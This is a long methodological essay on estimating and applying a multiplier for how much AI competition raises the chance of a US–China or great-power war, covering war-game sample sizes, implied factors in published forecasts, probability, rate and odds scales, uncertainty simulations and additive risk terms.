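Suppose researchers run 20 games with an AI command system and 20 without it, and war breaks out in eight of the first set and five of the second. The ratio is 1.6, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 4.1, so the experiment couldn't establish whether the system raises or lowers the risk of war. Distinguishing a 40% rate of war from a 25% rate would usually take about 150 games of each version. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports running hundreds of simulations about advanced AI. That would be enough for one such experiment if they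 had all been split between two versions of a single crisis, but RAND has used them to prepare officials and others for a variety of scenarios.

Like the arms-race studies, even a large experiment would miss any effect on how often crises begin. The ratio also has a ceiling, because at most 100% of the games with AI can end in war. If 60% of the games without AI end in war, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.7. The ceiling is lowest for games set on the brink of war, which designers tend to prefer.

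Chatbots can play hundreds of war games cheaply, which solves the problem of having too few games, but they replace the human players. The account of the Hoover game describes a February 2026 study from King's College London in which chatbots were extremely likely to make nuclear threats and use tactical nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's war games, found much the same when chatbots played hers, though other researchers have reduced the escalation by changing the chatbots' instructions. These results might be relevant if leaders take advice from chatbots in a crisis, but they don't show what leaders would do with that advice.

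War on the Rocks describes an AI-played game run in several versions. In the original, two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. When the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the two countries again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Each version was run only once, so the difference could easily be chance. Next, the designers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, whereas both sides had previously set their own agendas. This changed the country's goal, so it tested the effect of ambition rather than weapons. A study of AI competition could make the same mistake by giving players a better AI system and also telling them that they must win the race.

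Adding realism to a simulation can make it harder to isolate a cause. RAND's *Space Competition and the Dynamics of Conflict* used AI methods to build a complex model of conflict in space, and the researchers found that its complexity hampered their efforts to work out which conditions had produced which behaviour. A crude game is therefore more useful for estimating a multiplier if its versions differ in only one way than a detailed game whose versions differ in many.

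### What models and players suggest about leaders' beliefs

Mathematical models make their assumptions easier to see. In an earlier RAND report's model of the race to AGI, each side decides whether to speed up development by weighing the advantage of being first against the dangers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. These models show which choices make sense for each side given the payoffs. They don't estimate how often a war would happen, and different payoffs can reverse the result.

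*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a RAND exercise in which people played American officials. The scenario begins with intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support. China's moves were written into the scenario, and the report gives no probability of war.

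The players' recommendations depended largely on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did were more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China. Players more worried about the technology's safety were more open to an understanding with Beijing. This fits Powell's argument that expected shifts in power can lead to war, and suggests estimating m separately for each belief.

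Suppose m is 3 if leaders on either side become convinced that the first to AGI will dominate, and 1.1 if they don't. With a 30% chance that they become convinced, the average multiplier is:

m = 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1.1 = 1.67

With a 10% chance, the multiplier is 1.29. All of these inputs are invented, but an expert panel could estimate each one. Two analysts with different multipliers could then see whether they disagree about what leaders will believe or about what leaders will do if they believe it.

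## Judging multipliers that are implied or simply asserted

Until someone convenes such a panel, an analyst looking for a multiplier will mostly find published judgements about AI and war. A few writers state a factor, and others publish a baseline and a total from which a reader can calculate it. Most say only whether AI makes war more or less likely.

No well-known author seems to have stated a factor for the effect of AI on the risk of great-power war. The closest are the two forecasts from one member of Samotsvety, which imply a factor of about 3.2 for the arrival of superintelligence, not for competition over it. An anonymous web page from June 2026 states a factor for a cycle of debt and rivalry instead. It multiplies a base rate of 1% a year by 3 to 6 and reports a 35% to 55% chance of a major great-power war by 2050. Constant factors of 3 to 6 would give roughly 51% to 77%, so the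 reported range depends on assuming that the risk declines after 2030.

### Working out the factor behind the 80,000 Hours estimate

80,000 Hours publishes both of the numbers needed to work out a factor. Stephen Clare, who wrote the profile, puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. The same page reports 22% from his own 2022 model, which used only the record of past wars. Dividing one cumulative hazard by the other gives:

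Implied factor = ln(1 − 0.333) ÷ ln(1 − 0.22) ≈ 1.6

Clare does not attribute the difference to AI, so 1.6 is not his estimate of an AI multiplier, even though it is close to the midpoint from the arms-race studies. He gives AI as one of several reasons for the headline figure, along with close calls, diplomatic disputes and other people's forecasts, and his section on the AI race doesn't estimate how much the race adds.

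The headline figure is also older than that section. 80,000 Hours' *What the war in Ukraine shows us about catastrophic risks* announced the original profile in mid-2023. The profile's summary already gave the one-in-three estimate then and did not mention AI as a cause of war. The current summary keeps the estimate but adds that AI could change the balance of power "in ways that enhance the risk". A note to the AI section calls Joe Biden a former president, so the revision dates from 2025 or later. A December 2025 copy, 80,000 Hours' *Great power war*, already has the new wording.

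Clare may have included AI in his 2023 estimate and explained this only later. He may think AI adds a percentage point or two, too little to change "about one in three". Or he may not have redone the estimate. The page still quotes forecasts from March and June 2023, including a 17% chance of a US–China war before 2035, although Metaculus had dropped to 9% by the end of 2024. Because 2050 is closer, one in three also meant a higher annual risk in 2025 (about 1.6%) than in 2023 (about 1.5%), an increase Clare may not have intended. AI is now among his reasons for the number, but he gave the same number before he listed AI, so it is less certain that multiplying the 80,000 Hours figure by an AI factor would count AI twice.

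The two figures also describe different wars. In a footnote, Clare defines the headline figure as a 30% chance of a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. The 22% comes from a model of something more like a third world war. Its starting rate of two wars a century is for what Levy calls general wars, which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and cause at least 1,000 battle deaths per million people. Smaller wars are more common, so the headline figure should be higher than 22% even if AI has no effect.

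The table shows how the implied factor changes with the baseline. The 27% and 40% figures come from the variants of Clare's model that use the lower threshold.

| Baseline for a great-power war before 2050 | Factor implied by one in three | Factor implied by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (Clare's 45% by 2100, at a constant rate) | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 22% (Clare's model) | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 27% (1,000-death threshold before 1945) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
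| 40% (the same, with Korea counted) | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If the threshold is the same throughout, the implied factor falls below 1. This is also true for the larger kind of war. In 2023, Clare put the chance of a war that could reasonably be called World War III at 10% before 2050, less than half of his model's 22% estimate for the same event.

Other forecasts in the profile could also explain why he chose a number above 22%. It quotes chances of 17% for a US–China war before 2035, 19% for a China–India war before 2035, and 20% for a US–Russia war before 2050. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

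1 − 0.83 × 0.81 × 0.80 ≈ 46%

The average of 22% and 46% is 34%, although there is no sign that Clare calculated his figure that way.

The 1.6 therefore reflects every difference between Clare's judgement and one of his models. The AI factor he has in mind could be lower or higher than 1.6. For example, if he thought better crisis management had cut the risk by a fifth, an AI factor of 2 would produce the same total.

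### A multiplier without a value

Kempkey and colleagues include an explicit multiplier in one of their two models but do not give it a value. Model B describes how smaller wars could make a great-power war more likely without drawing the great powers in directly:

Risk of great-power war = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war

An instability effect of 1.0 means smaller wars make no difference, and a value above 1.0 means they make relations between the great powers more dangerous. Part of the effect is political. For example, military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russia, which left the region with new, untested commitments. The other part is technological, because smaller wars let armies test and spread new weapons. In Ukraine, a system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets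 a week.

Kempkey and colleagues judged the instability effect using the probability yardstick, a scale British intelligence analysts use to assign probability ranges to words ("likely" means roughly 55% to 75%). They consider it likely that the political part of the effect will grow as AI advances, for instance because convincing fake videos make it harder for rivals to trust what they see in a crisis. They consider it somewhat likely that the technological part will grow. These ratings are probabilities of an increase, and Kempkey and colleagues warn readers not to infer that the increase will be large. The yardstick was designed for events that either happen or don't, so it can't express the size of a change.

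A 65% chance of an increase is compatible with almost any average multiplier. If the increase would be 5%, the average multiplier is 0.65 × 1.05 + 0.35 × 1, or about 1.03. If the risk would triple, the average is 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 1, or 2.3.

They don't estimate the size of the increase in risk because it depends on open questions. Tools for verifying images might keep up with tools for faking them. AI weapons might favour defenders. The competition might end in stable deterrence, or it might not be an arms race. On the last point, they cite Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, who argues that military spending on AI is growing far more slowly than spending does in a real arms race. They conclude that an increase in great-power risk is plausible but "possibly modest".

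That is a fair reading of the evidence, but evidence about direction cannot settle the paper's main question, which is whether smaller wars are within a factor of ten of great-power war in importance. The paper therefore claims only that the subject deserves more research.

Even if the instability effect had a value, it would not be an AI multiplier, because it measures how much smaller wars change the risk. The AI multiplier would be the instability effect with AI divided by the effect without it. If smaller wars raise the risk by 20% without AI and by 40% with it, the AI multiplier is 1.4 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.17.

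The other two terms also risk double counting the effect of smaller wars. Kempkey and colleagues suggest taking the crisis and escalation rates from studies of past crises. Smaller wars were common during those crises too, so the historical rates already include much of their effect. The multiplier should cover only how much more destabilising today's smaller wars are than past ones.

They point out another double-counting problem in their own method. They assess each pathway from smaller wars to great-power war separately, without modeling interactions. If weapons tested in one war make proxy forces more dangerous in the next, separate assessments will understate the total. But the spread of AI technology drives several pathways at once, so separate assessments may also count it more than once. They list the shared causes in an appendix but don't try to determine which error is larger. Three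 separate pathways that each raise the risk by 20% would multiply it by 1.2³, or about 1.7, but if all three describe one trend, the factor is only 1.2.

### Arguments that give only a direction

Other writers describe the effect of AI entirely in words. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists many ways a race could lead to war. A nuclear power that is falling behind might let AI make launch decisions, much as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly automated retaliation. Two governments that judge each other's AI differently might both expect to win the same war. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its forces.

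They also list ways AI could promote peace, such as reducing scarcity, monitoring arms-control agreements and helping governments make binding commitments. They warn that a race could be "severely destabilizing", a phrase that could describe a multiplier of 1.3 or 3. With a baseline of 15%, a multiplier of 1.05 raises the chance of war before 2035 to about 16%, and a multiplier of 2 raises it to about 28%. In a government worried about falling behind, some officials would accept the first increase to stay ahead but not the second.

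Writers also disagree about whether AI raises or lowers the risk of war. *AI and the probability of conflict*, a LessWrong post, discusses a dominant country and a challenger that are both developing AGI that obeys its operators. It concludes that such AGI "would not greatly increase" the probability of conflict. It argues that very fast progress probably makes war less likely, because a weak challenger could not stop the leader, and a leader that attacked a nuclear-armed challenger would risk retaliation. If progress is slow, secrecy makes war more likely and better defences make it less likely. The post also uses an argument from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who wrote in 1958 that races over the quality of weapons are less dangerous than races over quantity, since a breakthrough can always reverse the ranking.

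*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches the opposite conclusion, that fast progress "looks to increase the risk" of leaders starting a nuclear war, for both rational and irrational reasons. This seems the safer assumption for the United States and China, because the LessWrong argument holds only if the challenger is too weak to strike first, and neither country is that weak.

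A change in a writer's opinion can also be mistaken for a multiplier. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's theory of commitment problems to superintelligence and concludes that AI-caused war is "more likely than I previously thought". This compares Delaney's opinion before and after working through the theory, whereas a multiplier compares the risk of war with and without AI competition. The quoted phrase would also fit an increase from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 30%.

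Delaney does give one number, a chance above 50% that if only one country develops superintelligence, it will gain a decisive advantage, after which no other country could constrain it. A commenter who had studied the question put this below 10%, mainly because it is so hard to disable an opponent's nuclear forces reliably. To estimate the probability of war from either figure, an analyst would also need the chance that a rival's leaders expect such an advantage and the chance that this expectation leads them to attack. The commenter doubted that governments would believe in the advantage.

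Funders use similar language. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* concludes in its summary that military AI has "the potential to increase the risk factors" for great-power war and other dangers. A large increase in one risk factor can raise the total risk only slightly. If hurried decisions account for a tenth of the risk of war and AI doubles that tenth, the total rises by 10%.

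### Testing a proposed number

Suppose an analyst claims that AI competition triples the risk of war. The claim needs a period. Contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the collection that includes Kreps's essay, disagree about whether the greatest danger comes in the uncertain years before AGI or from the race itself, so they might apply the same factor to different years. If AI triples the annual rate for two of the nine years before 2035 and has no effect in the other seven, the average factor is:

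(7 × 1 + 2 × 3) ÷ 9 ≈ 1.4

The tripling claim also needs a comparison case. Rendall and colleagues warn against a race and recommend restraint and cooperation, while *AI and the probability of conflict* is about how the arrival of obedient AGI would change the danger. Tripling could be right for only one of these comparisons, since two countries might both build AGI without racing.

A range shows how much readers can rely on a multiplier. 80,000 Hours considers any probability between 10% and 50% reasonable for a great-power war in the coming decades. If that covers the same period as the 22% baseline, it implies multipliers between 0.4 and 2.8. Quoting 1.6 as Clare's multiplier ignores both Clare's own uncertainty and the problem of definitions.

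The analyst should also be able to explain why the factor isn't half or double the number proposed. It makes more sense to halve and double only the part above 1, because halving 1.5 itself gives 0.75, which would mean that AI lowers the risk of war. The alternatives to 1.5 are then 1.25 and 2. With a 15% baseline, factors of 1.25, 1.5 and 2 give totals of about 18%, 22% and 28%. All three factors fall within the range of 1 to 2.2 supported by the arms-race studies, so an analyst who prefers 1.5 needs some other reason, such as a view about how likely leaders are to expect a decisive advantage. Without one, it would be more honest to report all three totals.

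It also helps to ask for the total risk directly, preferably before the analyst has multiplied anything. Someone who combines a 15% baseline with a factor of 4 is committed to a 48% chance of a US–China war before 2035. If the same person's direct answer is 25%, the factor that fits is:

ln(1 − 0.25) ÷ ln(1 − 0.15) ≈ 1.8

The baseline, the factor and the direct answer can't all be right. This person can lower the factor to 1.8, keep it at 4 and lower the baseline to about 7%, or decide that 48% is right after all. The direct answer isn't necessarily the best of the three, because people's sense of the overall danger rises and falls with the news.

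Few proposed factors would pass all these tests, but there is still a good case for publishing one. Anyone who recommends a costly policy because AI makes war more likely relies on some idea of how much more likely. An author who writes "I guess 1.5", rather than only that the danger is serious, gives critics something to test. They can ask for the comparison case, propose 1.1 and work out whether the policy still makes sense.

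The main objection to stating a number is that a guess can gain authority as people repeat it. In one member's account, the climate panel's answers became a "five-fold increase." Leaving out the number doesn't fully prevent this, since readers of "severely destabilizing" will supply their own numbers. Giving a range and publishing the working both help. Clare published his model, the headline and the footnote that defines it. Without these, readers couldn't discover that the gap between 22% and one in three may have nothing to do with AI.

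## Applying the multiplier without arithmetic errors

An analyst who has settled on a 15% baseline and a factor of 3 still has to decide what to multiply. "AI competition triples the risk of war" could refer to the cumulative probability of war before 2035, to the annual rate, or to the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The three readings give different answers:

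Tripling the probability: 3 × 15% = 45%

Tripling the annual rate: 1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%

Tripling the odds: 3 × (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 0.53, and 0.53 ÷ 1.53 ≈ 35%

The calculation for the annual rate starts from the 85% chance of peace over nine years. Tripling the risk in every year gives the same chance of peace as going through those nine years three times and avoiding war each time.

| Factor | Applied to the probability | Applied to the annual rate | Applied to the odds |
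|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 22.5% | 22% | 21% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| 3 | 45% | 39% | 35% |
| 7 | 105% | 68% | 55% |

For factors up to 1.5, simple multiplication is good enough, but a factor of 7 turns a 15% baseline into an impossible 105%. Professionals make this mistake too. *Estimating Transition Probabilities from Published Evidence* (Gidwani and Russell, 2020) describes an analysis of smoking cessation that took survival probabilities for smokers from US life tables and multiplied them by ratios from another study. At some ages, people who quit had a more than 100% chance of surviving. *Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) notes that medical guidelines still tell doctors to multiply a patient's baseline risk by a relative risk. That does little harm if the baseline is 1%, but at 15% a much smaller factor pushes the result past 100%.

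### Choosing a scale

Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, argue that the right scale for measuring an effect depends on how the cause works. Penicillin can trigger a severe allergic reaction in susceptible people, whatever their risk of having one for another reason, so multiplying each patient's baseline risk would be wrong. Similarly, if AI competition opened a new route to war, the estimate would need an added term.

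If AI instead makes existing crises more dangerous, the factor multiplies the annual rate. Suppose a serious US–China crisis occurs once every four years on average and has a 7% chance of becoming a war. The annual rate is then 0.25 × 7%, or about 1.8%, and if AI triples the 7%, the annual rate triples too. The annual rate is also the only one of the three scales on which the factor can change from year to year, so it is the best default.

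Published ratios come on several scales, however, and an analyst has to check which one a source uses.

| Kind of source | What its ratio compares | How to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of disputes that became wars | Probability of war per dispute | To the annual rate, if disputes stay as frequent |
| Regressions on pairs of countries, year by year | Odds of war in one year | To the odds for a single year, then compound |
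| Conditional forecasts | Probability over the whole period | To the annual rate, after converting both forecasts to hazards |
| An expert panel's estimate of the share of risk due to AI | Total risk with and without AI | To the annual rate |

Regression results are the easiest to misread. *Dyadic Models of Conflict*, a chapter from an online textbook, explains that researchers who study war nearly always use logistic regression, because it keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. Its coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios. In the chapter's example, which covers pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014, the coefficient for having a major power in the pair is 1.676, so the odds of a militarised dispute are about 5.3 times as high (e^1.676). A careless reader might take 1.676 itself as the multiplier.

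Each observation in such a dataset is one pair of countries in one year, so the odds ratio applies to a single year. A 15% baseline over nine years is about 1.8% a year, and at that level the odds and the probability are almost the same. Tripling the odds in each year and compounding gives 38%, close to the result of tripling the annual rate. Tripling the odds for the whole period gives 35%, but would misuse the regression.

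The ratios may also be inaccurate. According to *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations*, logistic regression can underestimate the probability of rare events such as wars, and correcting for this changes some estimated risks by as much as the effects researchers have reported.

Odds ratios are always further from 1 than probability ratios from the same data, and the gap can be huge when the event is common. Sample's arms-race table gives a probability ratio of 3.2 and an odds ratio of 3.9. Wallace's gives 19 and 104, because 82% of his disputes with an arms race became wars. Gidwani and Russell give a formula for converting one to the other, where p is the probability without the cause:

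Probability ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p + p × odds ratio)

An odds ratio of 1.5 multiplies a baseline probability of 10% by 1.43, but a baseline of 80% by only 1.07. As a rule of thumb, the odds ratio can be treated as a probability ratio if the event has less than a 10% chance of happening or the odds ratio is close to 1.

Rate ratios and probability ratios also diverge as the period gets longer. *Population attributable fraction*, a paper on counting the deaths caused by a risk factor, finds them nearly equal when the rate is low. In this example, tripling the annual rate multiplies the probability of war by 2.95 over one year, but only by 2.57 over nine.

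Dividing one conditional forecast by the other gives a probability ratio, but an analyst who has both forecasts can also calculate the rate ratio and the odds ratio. The Samotsvety forecaster's 60% with superintelligence and 25% without it imply a probability ratio of 2.4, a rate ratio of 3.2 and an odds ratio of 4.5. Each ratio turns 25% into 60% if it multiplies the matching quantity, whether probability, rate or odds. Multiplying the 25% probability by the odds ratio gives 112.5%, which is impossible.

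Even when applied correctly, the three ratios give different results on a new baseline. With a baseline of 15%, they give 36%, 40% and 44%. The forecaster assumed a baseline of 25%, so the forecasts can't show which result is right at 15%. The argument for 40% is that AI makes existing crises more dangerous.

A ratio is also a poor guide to the absolute change in risk. *What's the Risk*, a guide to these measures for medical researchers, notes that a ratio of 2 describes both a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 45% to 90%. Anyone who publishes a multiplier should therefore include the baseline.

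### A factor that changes over time

AI competition is unlikely to have the same effect every year. Suppose it makes no difference in the first four of the nine years before 2035 and triples the annual rate in the last five. The average factor is:

(4 × 1 + 5 × 3) ÷ 9 ≈ 2.1

P(war before 2035) = 1 − 0.85^2.1 ≈ 29%

That is ten percentage points lower than with a factor of 3 throughout. The average is right only if the baseline hazard is spread evenly over the nine years. Otherwise, the analyst should weight each year's factor by that year's share of the hazard. Someone who expects a war over Taiwan to come early might put two-thirds of the hazard in the first four years. The average factor then falls to about 1.7 and the chance of war to 24%. If two-thirds of the hazard is in the last five years instead, the factor is 2.3 and the chance of war is 32%.

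The factor could also rise and then fall. An analyst who agrees with Kreps that the years before AGI are the most dangerous might use a factor of 1 for the first four years, 3 for the next three, and 0.5 for the last two, when each side can judge the other more easily. The average is about 1.6, which gives a 22% risk of war over the nine years. Applying the peak factor of 3 to all nine years would give 39%.

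### An uncertain factor

Suppose an analyst thinks the factor is equally likely to be 1 or 5. The average is 3, which seems to imply a 39% chance of war. The correct method is to calculate the probability for each factor and average the results:

(15% + 56%) ÷ 2 ≈ 35%

The answers differ because each increase in the factor adds less risk than the one before. Raising it from 1 to 3 adds 24 percentage points, but raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 17, since many of the extra wars would happen in futures that already contain one. Using 3 therefore overstates the risk if the true factor is 1 by more than it understates the risk if the true factor is 5. A single factor of about 2.7 gives 35%.

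Peaceful years are also evidence about the factor, just as the long peace was evidence about Clare's two hypotheses. Four years without war are more likely if the factor is 1 (93%) than if it is 5 (70%). After four such years, the probability that the factor is 5 falls from 50% to 43%, and the average factor falls from 3 to 2.7. An analyst who uses 3 for the whole period leaves out this update.

If the baseline is uncertain too, a small simulation can combine the two ranges. One reasonable range for the baseline is 9% to 17%, the lowest and highest of the readings from 2023 to 2025 for Metaculus' question on a US–China war before 2035. For the multiplier, the arms-race studies supported a range of 1 to 2.2. The analyst can treat each as a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. The steps are:

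1. Convert the ends of the baseline range to cumulative hazards (H), which gives 0.094 and 0.186.
2. Draw a random H and a random m, each from a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) that fits its range.
3. Calculate 1 − e^(−m × H) and record the result.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, then report the average and the range that contains the middle 90% of results.

The average is about 18.5%, and the middle 90% of results run from 11% to 28%. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends would give a wider range, from 9% (the low baseline with a factor of 1) to 34% (the high baseline with a factor of 2.2). This wider range exaggerates the uncertainty, because both inputs fall at or below the bottom of their ranges in only about 1 draw in 400.

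This simulation draws the two inputs independently, which is sometimes wrong. Gidwani and Russell warn that unlinked inputs can produce implausible combinations. For example, an analyst who agrees with the forecasters about AI should get 15% whatever AI factor the 15% forecast already contains, because a lower baseline goes with a higher multiplier. If that factor could be anywhere from 1 to 1.5, independent draws could pair the 10% baseline with a multiplier of 1, or the 15% baseline with 1.5, producing totals from 10% to 22% when every total should be 15%.

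*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) has a simple way to keep linked estimates together. Like the method described here, it starts with a baseline without AI and then estimates how much AI adds, though for cyberattacks. Each round of its simulation picks one expert at random and uses all of that expert's estimates. A panel on war could do the same, so that an expert's low baseline is always paired with that expert's own multiplier.

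A companion paper shows how a simulation can produce a false multiplier. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, using language models in place of experts for most of the estimates. In two of the nine, expected harm was lower with current AI than without it, partly because the language models often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges for the AI case than the baseline had. The baseline ranges included a small chance of very high values, and losing those values lowered the average. Drawing one baseline and scaling it by m, as in the steps above, avoids this problem because both cases use the same draw.

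### Several factors at once

An analyst may have more than one factor in mind. Suppose AI competition makes crises 1.5 times as frequent, doubles the chance that a crisis leads to fighting, and makes fighting 1.5 times as likely to pass 1,000 deaths. Together these give:

1.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5

P(war before 2035) = 1 − 0.85^4.5 ≈ 52%

Multiplying the factors is correct here because every war has to pass through all three steps. Each factor should be estimated assuming the earlier ones already apply, and none can raise a step's probability above 100%. For example, if 80% of fights already passed 1,000 deaths, the last factor could be at most 1.25.

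The same three numbers combine differently if they apply to separate parts of the risk. Suppose a third of the baseline hazard comes from accidents at sea, a third from a planned invasion of Taiwan and a third from everything else, and that AI raises these by factors of 1.5, 2 and 1.5. The overall factor is their average, about 1.7, and the chance of war is 24%.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a similar dilution. Forecasters predicted that if a future laboratory trial found that AI improved people's performance on biological work fivefold, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

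Multiplying is most likely to mislead when the factors share a cause. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of biosecurity experts. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. These are increases by factors of 5 and about 4.2, and multiplying the baseline by both would give about 6% a year. But an AI that could do one of these things could probably help with the other, so experts who imagined the first were presumably already allowing for much of the second.

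The same problem would arise if a fear of losing the AI race caused a military build-up, a collapse in trade and hurried crisis planning. An analyst comparing futures with and without the build-up is also comparing futures with more and less fear, so the factor for the build-up includes some of the effect of the other two. To avoid counting the fear three times, the analyst can estimate the factors in order, asking how much each raises the risk once the previous ones are in place. The original factors of 1.5, 2 and 1.5 might then become 1.5, 1.4 and 1.1. Their product is about 2.3, which gives a 31% chance of war.

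It's also possible to model the shared cause directly, which Murray and colleagues do by making it a separate variable that influences all the others. Suppose there is a 30% chance that leaders come to fear losing the race. If they do, the combined factor is 4.5, and otherwise it is 1. The chance of war is then:

0.3 × 52% + 0.7 × 15% ≈ 26%

If we ignore the link between the factors and average each one separately, we get 1.15, 1.3 and 1.15. Multiplying the baseline by all three gives 24%, so treating the factors as independent makes this estimate slightly too low. It also hides the more important fact that there is a 30% chance of a future in which war is more likely than not.

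### Where more research would help most

Sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time to see how much the answer changes. Gidwani and Russell recommend doing this early, with rough placeholder values, and then dividing research effort according to the results. Unless the table shows other values, the baseline is 15% and a factor of 1.5 applies to the annual rate in all nine years.

| Change to the inputs | Chance of war before 2035 | Difference |
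|---|---|---|
| Baseline from 9% to 17% | 13% to 24% | 11 points |
| Factor from 1.2 to 2 | 18% to 28% | 10 points |
| Baseline from 4% (Clare's model) to 15% | 6% to 22% | 16 points |
| Factor from 1 to 2.2 | 15% to 30% | 15 points |
| Factor applies to the last five years, or to all nine | 19% to 22% | 3 points |
| Factor applies to the odds, or to the probability | 21% to 22.5% | under 2 points |

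Raising the baseline from 9% to 17% changes the total risk about as much as raising the multiplier from 1.2 to 2, and the same is true of the wider ranges, so an analyst estimating the total risk should refine both. The choice of scale makes little difference with a factor of 1.5 but would make much more with a factor of 3.

The multiplier matters more than the baseline when estimating only the risk that AI competition adds. With a 15% baseline, a factor of 1.2 adds about 3 percentage points and a factor of 2 adds about 13, nearly five times as much. With a factor of 1.5, raising the baseline from 9% to 17% increases the added risk only from about 4 points to 7. A funder deciding whether to work on AI competition would therefore gain much more from a better estimate of the multiplier than from a better estimate of the baseline.

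Further work on the multiplier is also likely to be more productive than further work on the baseline, because so little has been done. Hundreds of people have forecast a US–China war before 2035, while the evidence on the multiplier comes mostly from old arms races and a few forecasts about other subjects.

More research may not narrow the range at first, though. The nine human specialists in the cyberattack study by Murray and colleagues disagreed much more about how AI would change quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about how it would change probabilities. A multiplier, like a quantity, has no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 100%. Some of the disagreement on a war panel would be avoidable. If one expert gives a factor for the odds over the whole period and another gives one for the annual rate after 2030, their numbers will differ even if they agree about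 the danger, so the organisers should specify the scale and the years before asking for a number.

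## Adding causes of war that a multiplier leaves out

Multiplying a baseline by an AI factor assumes that AI changes how often existing causes lead to war. The risk that AI adds is then roughly proportional to the baseline. A factor of 1.2 adds about three percentage points to a baseline of 15%, one point to a baseline of 5% and nothing to a baseline of zero, whichever scale the analyst uses. A multiplier is suitable for modeling the effect of software that hurries decisions in a crisis, but not the risk of a war fought to stop a rival from building a decisive AI system.

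An analyst can include both effects by working with cumulative hazards:

H = m × H₀ + H_new

H₀ is the cumulative hazard of the baseline. H_new, the added term, is the cumulative hazard from causes of war that would not exist without AI. Suppose AI makes existing causes 1.2 times as dangerous and also creates a new cause with a 5% chance of starting a war before 2035, which makes H_new 0.0513. Then:

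15% baseline: H = 1.2 × 0.1625 + 0.0513 ≈ 0.246, or a 22% chance of war

5% baseline: H = 1.2 × 0.0513 + 0.0513 ≈ 0.113, or an 11% chance of war

Dividing H by H₀ gives the effective factor, the single multiplier that would produce the same total. It is 1.5 for the first baseline and 2.2 for the second, although AI does the same thing in both cases.

| Baseline | Total with m = 1.2 only | Total with the new cause as well | Effective factor |
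|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 6% | 6.3 |
| 5% | 6% | 11% | 2.2 |
| 15% | 18% | 22% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 35% | 38% | 1.3 |

An analyst therefore can't apply a factor calculated from one baseline to another. For example, an analyst might calculate a factor of 1.5 from the Metaculus baseline of 15%, then decide that Clare's historical 4% is more believable and apply the same factor to it. That would give 6%, but the two-part formula gives about 10%.

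Changing the forecast period causes a similar problem. A new cause might exist only for the few years in which one country seems about to pull far ahead, so its 5% wouldn't grow if the analyst extended the forecast from 2035 to 2050. The baseline would grow, so the effective factor would fall from 1.5 to 1.3.

### How radiation researchers make the same choice

Epidemiologists face this problem when they apply a cancer risk from one country to people in another. Much of the evidence on radiation and cancer comes from survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings, but some cancers are far more common in Japan than in the United States. The National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (BEIR VII, 2006) describes two ways to apply the Japanese results to Americans. Relative risk transport multiplies the American baseline by the factor found in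 Japan, while absolute risk transport adds the same number of extra cases as in Japan.

Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people in Japan get stomach cancer and that a dose of radiation raises this to 12. If the American baseline is 1 in 1,000, multiplying it by the same ratio gives 1.2, while adding the same 2 cases gives 3, so adding produces ten times as many extra cases. These numbers are invented, but stomach cancer is much more common in Japan, and one set of American estimates was nearly ten times as high with absolute transport (adding) as with relative transport (multiplying).

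The right method depends on how radiation interacts with a cancer's other causes. At low doses, radiation seems mainly to start cancers by damaging DNA. Chronic stomach inflammation mostly helps damaged cells divide, including those damaged by radiation, so multiplying the baseline makes sense for stomach cancer. If a cancer's other causes also work by starting tumours, adding makes more sense. Tobacco smoke probably acts at several stages, and the evidence on lung cancer is mixed. Among the bomb survivors, the risks from smoking and radiation seem to add, while studies of miners exposed to radon fit multiplication better.

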